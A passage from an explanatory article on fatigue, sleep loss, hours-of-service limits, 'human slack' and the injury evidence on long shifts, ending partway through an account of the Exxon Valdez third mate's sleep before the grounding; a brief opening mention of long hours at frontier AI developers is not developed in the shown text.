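# Fatigue and working-time limits in hazardous work, and long hours at frontier AI developers

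## What are fatigue, working-time limits and human slack?

Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform caused by lost sleep, long periods awake, work at hours when the body expects to sleep, or long or heavy work. It matters most in jobs where one person's slip can injure many others, so governments and professional bodies limit the hours of truck drivers, airline pilots and trainee doctors. The same concern now arises at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their engineers and the staff who test models for dangerous behaviour report working very long weeks around a launch.

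### Fatigue and its sources

The most widely used definition of fatigue comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, which calls it "a physiological state of reduced mental or physical performance capability". ICAO's *Manual for the Oversight of Fatigue Management Approaches* (2016) lists four causes: sleep loss, extended wakefulness, workload, and circadian phase (where a person is in the body's daily cycle). The definition concerns what people can do rather than how they feel. This distinction matters because people who sleep too little for several nights judge their own impairment less reliably.

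ICAO also describes fatigue as an imbalance between the demands of all waking activities, at work or elsewhere, and recovery from them. Tired muscles can recover without sleep, but all other recovery requires it. Neither resting on a sofa nor drinking coffee replaces sleep, though coffee masks sleepiness for up to about five hours.

The imbalance can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The simplest is one short night. Most healthy adults need seven to nine hours of sleep, and a single night with less lowers performance the next day. Several short nights in a row produce an accumulated shortfall called sleep debt. Someone who needs eight hours and gets six from Monday to Friday is ten hours behind by Saturday, and becomes more impaired as the week goes on. According to ICAO guidance, recovering from a sleep debt takes at least two full nights of sleep in a row.

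Time of day has a separate effect on fatigue. Even people who slept well the day before are least able to do mental or physical work during the circadian low, roughly 2 to 6 a.m., when the body clock most favours sleep. Night work also shortens sleep the next day, because the body clock largely keeps to the daylight cycle whatever the roster and sends a strong signal to wake about six hours after the low. A night worker who gets to bed at nine in the morning will get that signal within a few hours and sleep less than planned.

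Time awake is counted from waking up, which may be long before work starts, so work records can miss much of it. ICAO cites a study of long-haul pilots who flew without relief crew to take over while they slept. Their duty periods, measured from reporting for work to release from it, averaged 9.8 hours, less than half of the 20.6 hours they were awake on average on those days.

The last source of fatigue is time on task, the stretch of continuous work without a break. In a field study of air traffic controllers, fatigue ratings held fairly steady for up to four hours of continuous work when controllers rated their workload as low. When workload was high, the ratings climbed quickly after two hours, and the effect was clearer in controllers who had been awake for at least twelve hours. These are self-ratings, and ICAO acknowledges that there has been little research on how workload and fatigue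 interact. Still, the result suggests that the sources of fatigue compound each other. A mid-shift break relieves only the fatigue from time on task, so it can't make up for a week of short nights.

### Deadline pressure and burnout

Deadline pressure means having too little time for a task. It has some connection with fatigue, since ICAO lists workload among the causes of fatigue and counts time constraints as one aspect of workload. But either can occur alone. A well-slept engineer may have one hour at ten in the morning for a three-hour job, while a guard watching a quiet site at 4 a.m. may be fatigued without any deadline. The quiet adds to the guard's problem, because monotony exposes sleepiness that a busier job might hide.

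Burnout develops more slowly than fatigue. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been "successfully managed", with three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work (*Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, 2019). WHO classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. The definition doesn't mention sleep, so someone who has slept well for a month could still meet it.

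Fatigue, deadline pressure and burnout have different remedies. Sleep relieves fatigue, and more time or a smaller task relieves deadline pressure. Burnout probably needs a change in the work itself or in how managers run it.

People confuse the three partly because everyday speech uses "exhausted" for all of them, and official guidance can blur them too. *Fatigue management*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), repeats ICAO's physiological definition, then adds that fatigue can also be "mental or emotional" when a person is under strain, which is close to burnout. The three also tend to occur together. A late project brings a tight deadline and short nights, and may bring burnout as well if it drags on for months. Each can also contribute to the next. ICAO notes, for example, that people need time to wind down after demanding work, and that this can cut into sleep.

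The deeper difficulty is that fatigue is hard to measure. *Hours of Service of Drivers; Driver Rest and Sleep for Safe Operations* (2000), a proposal from the US truck-safety regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), includes the text of a 1999 letter on this problem from Jim Hall, then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. Hall wrote that investigators could test a driver for alcohol or drugs but had no comparable chemical test for fatigue. They had to infer it from witness statements, hours worked and slept in the days before, the time of the accident, the regularity of the schedule, or an admission by the operator. Estimates of the share of accidents that involve fatigue therefore ranged from very little to about a third, depending on the mode of transport.

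A record of 70-hour weeks is therefore not enough to distinguish the three conditions. A case for fatigue requires more specific evidence, such as hours slept, time since waking, or the time of night when the error happened.

### Human slack

Human slack is the rested time and spare attention that a workforce has beyond what normal work needs and can use to handle surprises.

Suppose a team of ten people each work 40 hours a week, and a problem comes up that needs another 200 hours within the week. The team can absorb it by working 60 hours each. If they already routinely worked 60 hours, they would have to work 80 to deal with the same problem.

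Whether those hours reduce sleep depends on what else people do in the week. Suppose each person needs 56 of the week's 168 hours for sleep (eight a night) and 45 for travel, meals, housework and family (about six and a half a day). That leaves 67 hours for work before it cuts into sleep.

| Normal week per person | Team's reserve before sleep suffers | Week with the 200-hour surge | Sleep left per night |
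|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 270 hours | 60 hours | 8 hours |
| 60 hours | 70 hours | 80 hours | about 6 hours |

The first team gives up leisure, while the second uses its last 70 spare hours and takes the other 130 from sleep, which is 13 hours per person, or nearly two hours a night. The 45-hour figure is an assumption, and it will be too low for the parent of a small child and too high for someone who lives beside the office and eats there. A different figure would change where the threshold falls, but there would still be one.

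Survey evidence supports the idea that longer work hours reduce sleep. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine publicised a study in which paid work was the main waking activity that people exchanged for sleep. The academy reported that people who slept six hours or less worked 1.55 hours more on weekdays than normal sleepers, and 1.86 hours more on weekends or holidays. *Sleep Duration and Waking Activities*, an analysis of US survey data from 2015 to 2017, also linked longer work time to sleep durations outside the recommended range, though it found the same for television, socialising and travel. These are correlations, and people who need little sleep may choose long hours, so the figures cannot show how much sleep a particular person would lose during a particular surge in work.

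Budgets and accounts do not show the loss of this reserve, and can even record it as a gain. Suppose a manager cuts the first team from ten people to seven and the 400 hours of work still gets done. Each person now works about 57 hours. If they draw equal salaries, the wage bill has fallen by 30 percent with output unchanged, so productivity appears to have risen. But the reserve has dropped from 270 hours to about 70, and the 200-hour surge would now mean 86-hour weeks. Payroll records would show overtime paid by the hour, but they don't show extra hours from salaried staff. When the harm eventually appears, it tends to look like one person's mistake, and because there is no test for fatigue, it is hard to trace that mistake to a staffing decision made a year earlier.

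In *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993), a case study of a nuclear power plant, Paul R. Schulman argued that organisations with shrinking margins lose slack, and that their managers are then tempted to fix performance in place with elaborate rules and sharply divided responsibilities. Schulman attributed the plant's reliability to managing fluctuations in working relationships and practices, which kept slack available as protection. One plant cannot establish a general law, but ICAO's advice to regulators is consistent with Schulman's argument. Among other things, it suggests examining whether an airline or air traffic service makes business decisions that use up safety buffers, and whether it has enough staff to cover sickness.

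Slack costs money, and an organisation that never faces a surge will have paid for capacity it did not use. But an organisation without slack cannot add it when a surge comes. New staff need supervision, and ICAO points out that supervising them adds to the workload of experienced staff, who are already short of time during a surge.

### What working-time limits protect

Legal safety limits on working hours have a long history on the US railways. The U.S. Congress (1907) barred companies from keeping train crews on duty for more than 16 consecutive hours and required 10 hours off afterwards. It also set a limit of 9 hours in 24 for telegraph operators and dispatchers at posts open day and night. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that enforced the railway law, introduced the first federal rules for truck drivers in 1938. Within six months, according to Land Line's *Trucking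 History* (2025), it changed them to allow 10 hours of driving and 8 hours of rest in a 24-hour period. FMCSA later observed that modern research on sleep and the body clock did not yet exist when the Commission chose those numbers.

Legal limits on working time, usually called hours-of-service rules, normally combine several kinds of limit. A cap on the duty period limits time awake and time on task, but its effect depends heavily on what counts as duty. ICAO includes paperwork, training, travel to a posting and standby that is likely to cause fatigue, because a pilot who has spent the morning in a classroom is not fresh for an afternoon flight. A cap on driving or flying time alone limits time at the controls but not the rest of the working day.

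The minimum rest between duties has to be longer than the sleep it is meant to protect. Someone with eight hours off who travels an hour each way and spends an hour eating and washing has five hours left for sleep. A night on call at home is also less restful than a free night, even if no call comes. In one laboratory study that ICAO describes, people who had been told that a noise might wake them took longer to fall asleep and lay awake longer during the night, although the noise never came.

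Daily limits still allow sleep debt to build up. A worker on duty for 14 hours and off for 10, every day, works 98 hours a week without exceeding a 14-hour cap. Weekly and monthly caps exist to stop this. Compulsory days off let people recover from the sleep debt they already have. Recovery takes two full nights in a row, so a day off that begins when a night shift ends may not be enough, because it may contain only one.

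None of these limits alone accounts for the circadian low. ICAO reports that states that have recently revised their rules have moved to linked sets of limits. For example, the maximum duty length may depend on the start time, or a long night duty may be allowed only after a longer rest. The main alternative is fatigue risk management, where a company collects data on its workers' fatigue and manages schedules accordingly. In aviation, this approach still requires maximum duty times and minimum rest periods, but the company proposes them and the regulator approves them.

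Some limits on working time, such as those in union agreements and social legislation, have little to do with safety, and ICAO advises regulators to assess what each one contributes to safety before relying on it. Any cap can also do only so much about deadline pressure, because it reduces hours without reducing the work. Unless the employer adds people or drops tasks, the same staff must do the same work faster.

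ICAO describes its prescribed maximums as "outer limits, not targets", and the ten-person team shows why this matters. Under a 60-hour weekly cap, the team could lawfully take on the whole 200-hour surge if each person normally worked 40 hours. If their employer already scheduled them for 60, they would comply with the cap every week but have no lawful hours left for the surge.

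## What do lost sleep and long hours do to performance and accident risk?

Sleep researchers have measured in laboratories how lost sleep, time awake and the body clock affect performance. Workplace evidence is harder to interpret because employers rarely assign long shifts at random.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

The standard account of how these influences combine is the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély of the University of Zurich began presenting in 1979. The first process is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The second is the body clock, which follows a daily cycle whether or not the person has slept. Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, write that every current model used in fatigue risk management draws on both processes to some extent.

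Borbély (2022), in *The two-process model of sleep regulation*, traces the idea to an experiment on rats. The researchers kept the animals awake for 24 hours, then let them sleep at the start of darkness, when rats are normally active. Slow brain waves, a marker of deep sleep, increased straight away and again about 12 hours later, when the rats usually slept. The first increase reflected the lost sleep and the second reflected the body clock. The Zurich group later destroyed the brain's master clock in some rats, which lost their daily rhythm but still slept more deeply after being kept awake. The two processes, the need for sleep and the body clock, therefore seem at least partly separate.

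In the version that Borbély published with Serge Daan and Domien Beersma in 1984, sleep pressure rises quickly after waking and then more slowly as it nears a ceiling:

H(t) = 1 − (1 − H₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

Here t is the number of hours since waking, H₀ is the pressure remaining at the moment of waking, and 1 is the ceiling. The constant of 18.2 hours sets the speed. Over that time, the gap between the current pressure and the ceiling shrinks to about 37 percent of its starting size. Skeldon and Dijk use 0.17 as the average level at which sleepers wake, which gives these values:

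| Hours awake | Calculation | Sleep pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | starting value | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1 − 0.83 × 0.644 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1 − 0.83 × 0.415 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 1 − 0.83 × 0.267 | 0.78 |

The units are arbitrary, so 0.78 does not mean 78 percent impaired. The model's average threshold for falling asleep is 0.67, and a person reaches it after just under 17 hours awake.

The last eight hours add the least pressure (0.12, against 0.30 for the first eight), but most people find them by far the hardest because of the body clock. In the model, the body clock moves the threshold for falling asleep between a high of 0.79 and a low of 0.55 over the day. Suppose the low comes at 4 a.m. and someone has been up since 7 the previous morning. After 21 hours awake, their pressure is 0.74, which is 0.19 above the threshold. If they stay up until 4 p.m., they will have been awake for 33 hours and their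 pressure will be 0.86, but the threshold will have risen to 0.79, so they will be only 0.07 above it. According to the model, staying awake takes less effort that afternoon than it did twelve hours earlier, even though they have not recovered at all. This matches the experience of people who have worked through the night and felt better the next day.

A laboratory study from February 2026 shows the two processes acting together. *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules* reports that well-rested people performed about equally well throughout 16 hours awake. People who had stayed up for 21 hours, until early morning, were sleepier, less vigilant and slower to process information.

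The constants are less precise than they look. Borbély recalls that the rising curve was at first assumed without data. The figure of 18.2 hours comes from an experiment on eight healthy people, according to *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*. *Topographical aspects in the dynamics of sleep homeostasis in young men* later reported constants between 16.9 and 25.9 hours, fitted to recordings from different parts of the scalp. In the same formula, those constants give a pressure between 0.67 and 0.80 after 24 hours. Skeldon and Dijk add that much longer constants, around 45 hours, may be appropriate for predicting performance rather than sleep.

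The model has a more serious problem when someone sleeps too little for several nights in a row. During sleep, pressure falls with a time constant of 4.2 hours, so most of it is gone early in the night. For someone who regularly sleeps eight hours, the formulas give a pressure on waking of 0.09. If that person switches to four hours a night, the figure rises to 0.27 after the first short night and 0.29 after the second, and is still 0.29 after the third. So the model predicts that short nights after the second do almost no further damage.

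### Several short nights in a row

Hans Van Dongen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested the effects of lost sleep in 2003. They kept 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Three groups were allowed four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights, and a fourth went three nights without sleep. The main measure was the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, in which a person watches a display for ten minutes and presses a button each time a counter starts, which happens at irregular intervals. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse.

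Lapses kept increasing over the two weeks in the four-hour and six-hour groups. As soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out, the six-hour group reached the level of one sleepless night on lapses and on a working-memory test. Only the four-hour group reached the level of two sleepless nights on those two measures, and even that group reached only the one-night level on a mental arithmetic task. People often overstate the result by citing the experiment as proof that two weeks of six-hour nights are as bad as two nights without sleep.

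Van Dongen's team found that lapses in all the groups tracked a single quantity, the total time spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone awake for 18 hours a day exceeds that by just over two hours, or about 30 hours in two weeks. Someone awake for 20 hours a day accumulates about 58.

The volunteers' sleepiness ratings rose at first and then changed little, while their test results kept getting worse. By the end they were mostly unaware of how impaired they were. This matters for any workplace that relies on staff to say when they're too tired to continue, because the people who have slept badly for longest may feel they have adapted.

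Gregory Belenky's group at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research reached a similar conclusion in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues, 2003). They recruited 66 people with commercial drivers' licences, aged 24 to 62, and assigned each to three, five, seven or nine hours in bed for seven nights, followed by three recovery nights of eight hours.

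| Time in bed | Average sleep | During the seven short nights | After three recovery nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 7.9 hours | no change | no change |
| 7 hours | 6.3 hours | slightly slower, no more lapses | still slower than at the start |
| 5 hours | 4.7 hours | slower, more lapses | still slower, more lapses |
| 3 hours | 2.9 hours | steadily slower, many more lapses | better, but not back to normal |

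Sleepiness ratings rose only in the three-hour group, although people in the five-hour group reacted more slowly and lapsed more often. During the recovery nights, the three-hour group's ratings returned to normal but its reaction speed did not.

The two experiments disagree on whether performance keeps falling. In Belenky's five-hour and seven-hour groups, it seemed to settle at a lower level after a few days, whereas Van Dongen's six-hour group kept declining. Belenky's study lasted half as long and had only 13 to 16 people per group with usable test results, so it could easily have missed a slow decline. The seven-hour group's result is also the weakest in the study, because the drop in speed became statistically significant only during the recovery nights. Still, both found that people can perform worse for days on an amount of sleep that many workers would consider tolerable. The Sleep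 Research Society's *Why We Need Sleep* (2024) applies the finding to an ordinary working week, in which attention gets worse with each of five six-hour nights.

Recovery can take longer than the two full nights of sleep that ICAO gives as a minimum. Belenky's subjects had not recovered after three nights of eight hours in bed. Boredom with the tests can't explain this, because the nine-hour group took the same tests and stayed at its starting level. *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, a 2010 experiment on 159 adults, tested recovery after a single night. Some impairment remained even in people who spent ten hours in bed after five nights of four hours. Belenky and colleagues suggest that the brain adapts to short sleep by limiting its own capacity, and that this limit takes days to lift. This is still a hypothesis, because they did not measure such a change in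 the brain. If it is right, a team that takes a weekend off after a hard fortnight will start the next week with less spare capacity than its rota suggests.

### The comparison with alcohol

Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid wanted to express fatigue on a scale the public already understood. In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997), they tested 40 people twice on a computer task that involved tracking a moving target. On one occasion the subjects stayed awake for 28 hours. On the other, they drank alcohol every half hour until their blood alcohol reached about 0.10 percent. After 17 hours awake, they performed as poorly as they did at 0.05 percent, the legal driving limit in many countries. After 24 hours, their performance matched their level at roughly 0.10 percent.

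Safety campaigns often repeat this comparison, usually without stating its limits. It rests on one tracking task, and other tasks give different results. In a second experiment, by Lamond and Dawson in 1999, 22 people aged 19 to 26 did four tasks under similar conditions, with a placebo drink as an additional control. soon.works' *Is 17 Hours Awake Really Like Being Legally Drunk?* notes that the experiments disagree on how many hours awake match a given dose of alcohol. *The importance of extended working hours for work-related injuries* (Garde, 2021) equates 18 hours awake with 0.05 percent blood alcohol.

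The design also mixes the effects of time awake and time of night. The subjects drank during the day but reached their seventeenth hour awake in the early morning, close to the circadian low, which accounts for part of the impairment. Someone who wakes at 3 a.m. and works until 8 p.m. has also been awake for 17 hours, but their body clock still promotes alertness in the evening. The comparison is best read as a rough guide to the size of the effect in people who work into the night.

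### Which tasks suffer most

The Psychomotor Vigilance Test is a deliberately dull button-pressing task, so it leaves open whether sleep loss does as much damage to the harder tasks in skilled work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles covering 1,533 people, most of whom had gone without sleep for 24 to 48 hours. It expressed each result as an effect size, the drop in the average score divided by the normal spread of scores.

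| Type of task | Example | Drop in accuracy | Drop in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | press a button when a light appears | 0.76 (lapses) | 0.73 |
| Working memory | hold a short list in mind and check an item against it | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Complex attention | respond to some signals and hold back on others | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Short-term memory | recall a list of words | 0.38 | not measured |
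| Processing speed | match symbols to digits against the clock | 0.25 (uncertain) | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | find the missing piece of a pattern | 0.13 (uncertain) | not measured |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.76 means the average person without sleep has more lapses than about 78 percent of rested people. The corresponding figure for reasoning is 55 percent, where 50 would mean no effect. The data in the two cells marked uncertain are also compatible with no effect.

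One explanation is that tired people can compensate for lost sleep when a task is interesting enough to hold their attention, but not when it is monotonous. This fits the laboratory results fairly well, and would also explain how an engineer can solve a difficult problem at 3 a.m. and then miss an alarm.

But the figure for reasoning is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it rests on 12 results that vary widely. On one logical reasoning test, two studies found drops of more than 1.2 and two others found none. Lim and Dinges also left out experiments on decision-making, because these measured such different things that an average would have meant little. The table therefore does not cover judgement in a changing situation, which is often what matters most in an emergency.

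Yvonne Harrison and James Horne argued in a 2000 review that sleep loss particularly affects the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain that handles planning and flexible thinking, and that tests of vigilance alone miss this. Lim and Dinges describe an experiment by the same group in which young adults stayed awake for 36 hours and then did worse at remembering the order of events, producing words, and suppressing a habitual response. They could still recognise things they had seen before as well as usual. The young adults' results resembled those of healthy people aged 55 to 64.

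Paul Whitney and colleagues tested a more specific version of the claim in 2015, in *Feedback Blunting*. Their 26 subjects had to learn from feedback which numbers to respond to and which to ignore. Partway through, the experimenters reversed the rule without telling them. Rested people noticed that their answers had become wrong and adjusted. People who had been awake for more than two days largely failed to adjust, and they also had weaker bodily reactions to being told whether they were right.

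Other evidence suggests that complex thinking is not especially vulnerable to sleep loss. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, a 2012 experiment that gave the same people many kinds of test, found larger effects on alertness and sustained attention than on working memory and executive functions. Making the memory task harder did not increase the effect of sleep loss. Results on suppressing a response are also inconsistent, so Choong, Byrne and colleagues set out to pool them in *A meta analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation*.

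These findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of task. Most laboratory tests of reasoning have a fixed rule and a right answer, and a person who makes an effort can get through them on little sleep, but Whitney's task changed the rule. A tired worker may therefore carry out a familiar analysis correctly and be slow to see that the situation no longer fits it. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a small experiment with far more sleep loss than a normal working week involves. It is a reason for caution about tired judgement, but it does not show how much ordinary sleep loss impairs judgement.

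Sleep loss also impairs learning. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, a pair of meta-analyses, reports an effect size of 0.62 when people lose sleep before learning something and 0.28 when they lose it afterwards. On that evidence, people briefed after a sleepless night will remember less of the briefing than rested people would.

### Individual differences

People vary widely around all these averages. One night without sleep badly impairs some people and barely affects others. For *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (2004), Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues deprived the same volunteers of sleep on several occasions to test whether such differences were due to chance. Those who did badly the first time tended to do badly again, however much they had slept in the preceding week, so the researchers describe vulnerability to sleep loss as a trait.

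Age is a poor guide to who is vulnerable to sleep loss. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent*, a 2025 study, found medium to large differences between younger and older adults in signs of falling asleep, such as involuntary sleeps lasting a few seconds, but only small differences in ordinary lapses and reaction times. Younger adults also varied greatly among themselves.

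It is hard to assign night work to the people who tolerate it best, because volunteers judge their own decline poorly. Someone who claims to need little sleep may be reporting how they feel rather than how they perform. Repeated testing could identify the resistant people, but resistance on one task does not guarantee resistance on another. A rule that applies to everyone will be stricter than some workers need and too loose for others.

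### Injuries and hours at work

Laboratory findings on sleep loss can apply to the workplace only if long or late shifts reduce sleep, and there is good evidence that late ones do. *Working hours and health*, a 2024 review, describes home recordings in which workers slept about five and a half hours around night and early-morning shifts, and over two hours more around day and afternoon shifts. A run of night shifts therefore puts a worker close to the conditions of Van Dongen's six-hour group.

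The evidence on overtime is less direct. A Japanese survey published in September 2026, *Association between ensuring a daily rest period in the workplace*, found that people who worked more overtime were more likely to be short of sleep. Among those working over 40 hours a week, the odds of short sleep were about 22 percent lower in workplaces that ensured at least 11 hours of rest between working days. However, *The Effect of Long Working Hours and Overtime on Occupational Health*, a 2019 review, cites a study in which people who worked more than 40 to 60 hours a week had fewer sleep problems.

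The most recent meta-analysis, *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness* (Vieten, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2026), combined 48 studies and found that workers were sleepier on night shifts than on day shifts and less sleepy on afternoon shifts. Sleepiness also increased with shift length. All the studies used workers' own ratings, which in the laboratory stop rising after a few nights of short sleep. A long run of shifts may therefore affect performance more than these ratings indicate.

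Injuries are a more objective measure than sleepiness because someone usually records them. In a 2003 review of the industrial evidence, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker found that risk was about 18 percent higher on afternoon shifts and 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Over successive night shifts, risk was about 6 percent higher on the second night than on the first, 17 percent higher on the third and 36 percent higher on the fourth. Within a shift, risk stayed fairly flat for the first eight hours, then climbed to about double in the twelfth hour. Dorothee Fischer and colleagues updated these estimates in a 2017 meta-analysis and again found more injuries on night shifts and late in long shifts.

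The best-known study of weekly hours is Dembe and colleagues (2005), *The impact of overtime and long work hours on occupational injuries*. It used a national survey to track the jobs, schedules and injuries of 10,793 Americans from 1987 to 2000. Jobs with overtime had a 61 percent higher rate of injury and illness than jobs without it. Days of 12 hours or more were associated with a 37 percent higher rate, and weeks of 60 hours or more with a 23 percent higher rate. The respondents reported 5,138 injuries and illnesses over 89,729 years of working time, or between five and six per hundred years worked. A 61 percent increase on that rate is a few more injuries or illnesses a year per hundred workers.

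In a later review, *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, Matre and colleagues (2021) found only four studies that compared overtime with no overtime. Together, these showed a 21 percent higher risk of an incident with overtime, but the margin of error ran from 43 percent lower to 157 percent higher. One of the four linked six or more hours of overtime to fewer incidents. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Their result does not contradict Dembe's 61 percent, which lies well within their margin of error, but other studies have not yet confirmed the size of the effect.

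### Eight-hour and twelve-hour shifts

Many employers choose between eight-hour and twelve-hour shifts, which can be compared by applying the hourly pattern of risk to the same total hours. Suppose a worker does 48 hours a week, either as six 8-hour shifts or as four 12-hour shifts. If the risk is 1 unit in each of the first eight hours, then rises by a constant percentage each hour until it doubles in the twelfth, roughly as Folkard and Tucker described, hours nine to twelve carry 1.19, 1.41, 1.68 and 2.00 units.

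| Schedule | Risk per shift | Shifts per week | Risk per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour shifts | 8.0 | 6 | 48.0 |
| 12-hour shifts | 14.3 | 4 | 57.1 |

The longer shifts carry about 19 percent more risk for the same amount of work, but this figure depends heavily on the risk in the last hour. If the twelfth hour were only a third riskier than the first eight, the difference would be about 7 percent.

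The gap is smaller for night work, because the eight-hour schedule needs six nights in a row and the twelve-hour schedule only four. Folkard and Tucker's figures stop at the fourth night. If the fifth and sixth nights are as risky as the fourth, the average night is 22 percent riskier than a first night in the six-night run and 15 percent riskier in the four-night run. The twelve-hour schedule is then about 12 percent riskier than the eight-hour one, instead of 19 percent. If risk keeps rising after the fourth night, the gap shrinks further.

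The calculation leaves out some advantages of twelve-hour shifts. Working four shifts a week instead of six means two fewer commutes, fewer handoffs between workers in which information can get lost, and three days off instead of one to recover from sleep debt. But it also leaves only 12 hours between one shift and the next. Twelve-hour shifts are therefore probably somewhat riskier per hour worked, but an employer who switches to eight-hour shifts may gain little if workers lose the extra days off.

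### Why the injury figures are hard to interpret

When the risk of injury per hour is the same, people who work 60 hours a week will have 50 percent more injuries a year than people who work 40, even if they are no more tired. Counting injuries per worker would make this difference look like an effect of fatigue, so researchers need to count injuries per hour worked. Dembe's team calculated injury rates against accumulated working time, which removes much of the problem.

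Job type is harder to account for. Construction, haulage and hospital work involve both danger and overtime, so in a simple comparison the danger of the job would look like an effect of long hours. Dembe's analysis adjusted for occupation and industry, as well as age, sex and region, but this may not fully remove the problem. Two people with the same job title in the same industry can do very different work, and the one whose site is short-staffed or behind schedule may have both more overtime and more danger. The journal's press release, carried by Newswise, therefore went too far in stating that the extra risk had nothing to do with how hazardous the job was. An observational study of this kind can establish an association but not a cause, as soon.works' *Does Overtime Cause Injuries, or Do Hazardous Jobs Use More of It?* argues.

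People who work different schedules can also differ in many other ways. *Permanent night work and risk of injuries*, a study published in July 2026, used payroll records for 192,711 employees. Permanent night workers included a higher proportion of men than most other groups, permanent day workers included fewer nurses, and people who alternated between days and nights worked longer shifts. A raw comparison of night and day workers in these records would therefore also reflect differences in sex, occupation and shift length.

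Workers also choose their hours to some extent, which can bias the results in either direction. People who volunteer for overtime may be healthier and less sensitive to lost sleep, and those who get hurt or can't cope tend to leave. Both would make long hours look safer than they are for the average person. But people who need the money may take overtime when they're already worn out from a second job, which would make long hours look more dangerous than they are.

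Researchers can control for these differences by comparing people with themselves. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries*, a 2020 study of Finnish hospital staff, compared each injured person's schedule around the day of the injury with the same person's schedule at another time. Age, sex, temperament and general resistance to sleep loss can't distort this comparison, because they are the same at both times. The odds of an injury were 33 percent higher on shifts that followed a night shift, and 23 percent higher during shifts of 12 hours or more.

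The first of these results fits the laboratory evidence well, since people sleep badly after a night shift. If the 23 percent in the second refers to whole shifts, the risk per hour was lower on 12-hour shifts than on 8-hour ones, because they last 50 percent longer. Some of the other results conflict with Folkard and Tucker. The odds of injury were not higher during night shifts themselves, and *The association between the use of shift schedule evaluation tool* reports that neither the number of night shifts nor the length of the working week was linked to injury in the Finnish study. Hospital staff may do fewer risky tasks at night, such as lifting and moving patients, which could hide an effect of fatigue.

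Comparing people with themselves still doesn't control for what else was happening that day. A nurse may work a 12-hour shift because two colleagues are off sick, and then be rushed as well as tired. Experiments that randomly assign schedules reduce this problem, and the largest ones compared shifts for doctors in training.

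## How strong is the case that fatigue caused the Exxon Valdez grounding and the Colgan Air crash?

Injury statistics can show that tired workers have more accidents, but not that fatigue caused a particular one. Investigators of a single accident have no rested crew to compare with the crew that failed, and the people who made the errors may be dead.

The grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989 and the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009 are two of the best-known American accidents attributed to fatigue. The NTSB investigated both and named fatigue in the probable cause of the grounding, its formal statement of why the accident happened. It concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both Colgan pilots, but it did not include fatigue in the probable cause of the crash or among the contributing factors.

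### How investigators infer fatigue

Investigators have to establish that someone was fatigued, and then that fatigue explains what they did wrong.

Investigators first reconstruct the person's recent sleep, time awake and body-clock time. The NTSB's report on the Colgan crash, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), did this for a 72-hour period using phone records, text messages, logins to a crew-scheduling system and accounts from colleagues who had seen the pilots asleep. Such evidence narrows down how long a pilot slept but doesn't measure it. A login at 3:10 a.m. proves that he was awake then, but he may also have been awake during a four-hour gap between logins.

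It is harder to establish that fatigue caused the error. Under the test the NTSB applied to Colgan, the performance failures have to be clear and consistent with the known effects of fatigue, and investigators have to consider other explanations. Tired people miss signals, react slowly and make poor decisions, but rested people do these things too.

Fatigue is also common on journeys that end safely. Deborah Hersman, the NTSB's chairman at the time, cited a 1999 NASA study in which 80 percent of regional airline pilots said they had nodded off during a flight. If so many tired crews land safely, a crew's fatigue before a crash could be a coincidence. To rule that out, investigators would need to know how many crews on similar, uneventful flights were equally tired. A 1994 NTSB study of 37 major accidents involving crew error found that crews who had been awake for longer than the median for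 their position made more errors, but it included no uneventful flights for comparison.

### The third mate's day on the Exxon Valdez

A few minutes after midnight on 24 March 1989, the Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 258,000 barrels of crude oil. The third mate, Gregory Cousins, was the only officer on the bridge.

The ship had reached the oil terminal at 11:30 p.m. on 22 March, and Cousins came off watch 20 minutes later. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter to the Coast Guard, he went to bed some time after 1 a.m., and a shipmate may have called him as early as 5:20 to relieve the second mate. Cousins and the second mate were covering the chief mate's watch as well as their own, working roughly six hours on and six hours off. Cousins had the afternoon off. A crew member saw him on deck, and he also tested water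 for salinity and stood in for the chief mate at supper. He testified that he napped in between.

The NTSB concluded that Cousins could have had as little as five to six hours of sleep in the 24 hours before the grounding, made up of four hours that night and a nap of one or two hours. This is the low end of what was possible, although people often quote it as a measurement. Other accounts differ widely. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), a state inquiry, contrasted the company's account with testimony that Cousins had been awake and mostly at work for up to 18 hours. *A Gordian Knot* (Roberts and Moore, 1992), a study of the organisations involved, reported that he slept longer that night but took only a short nap.

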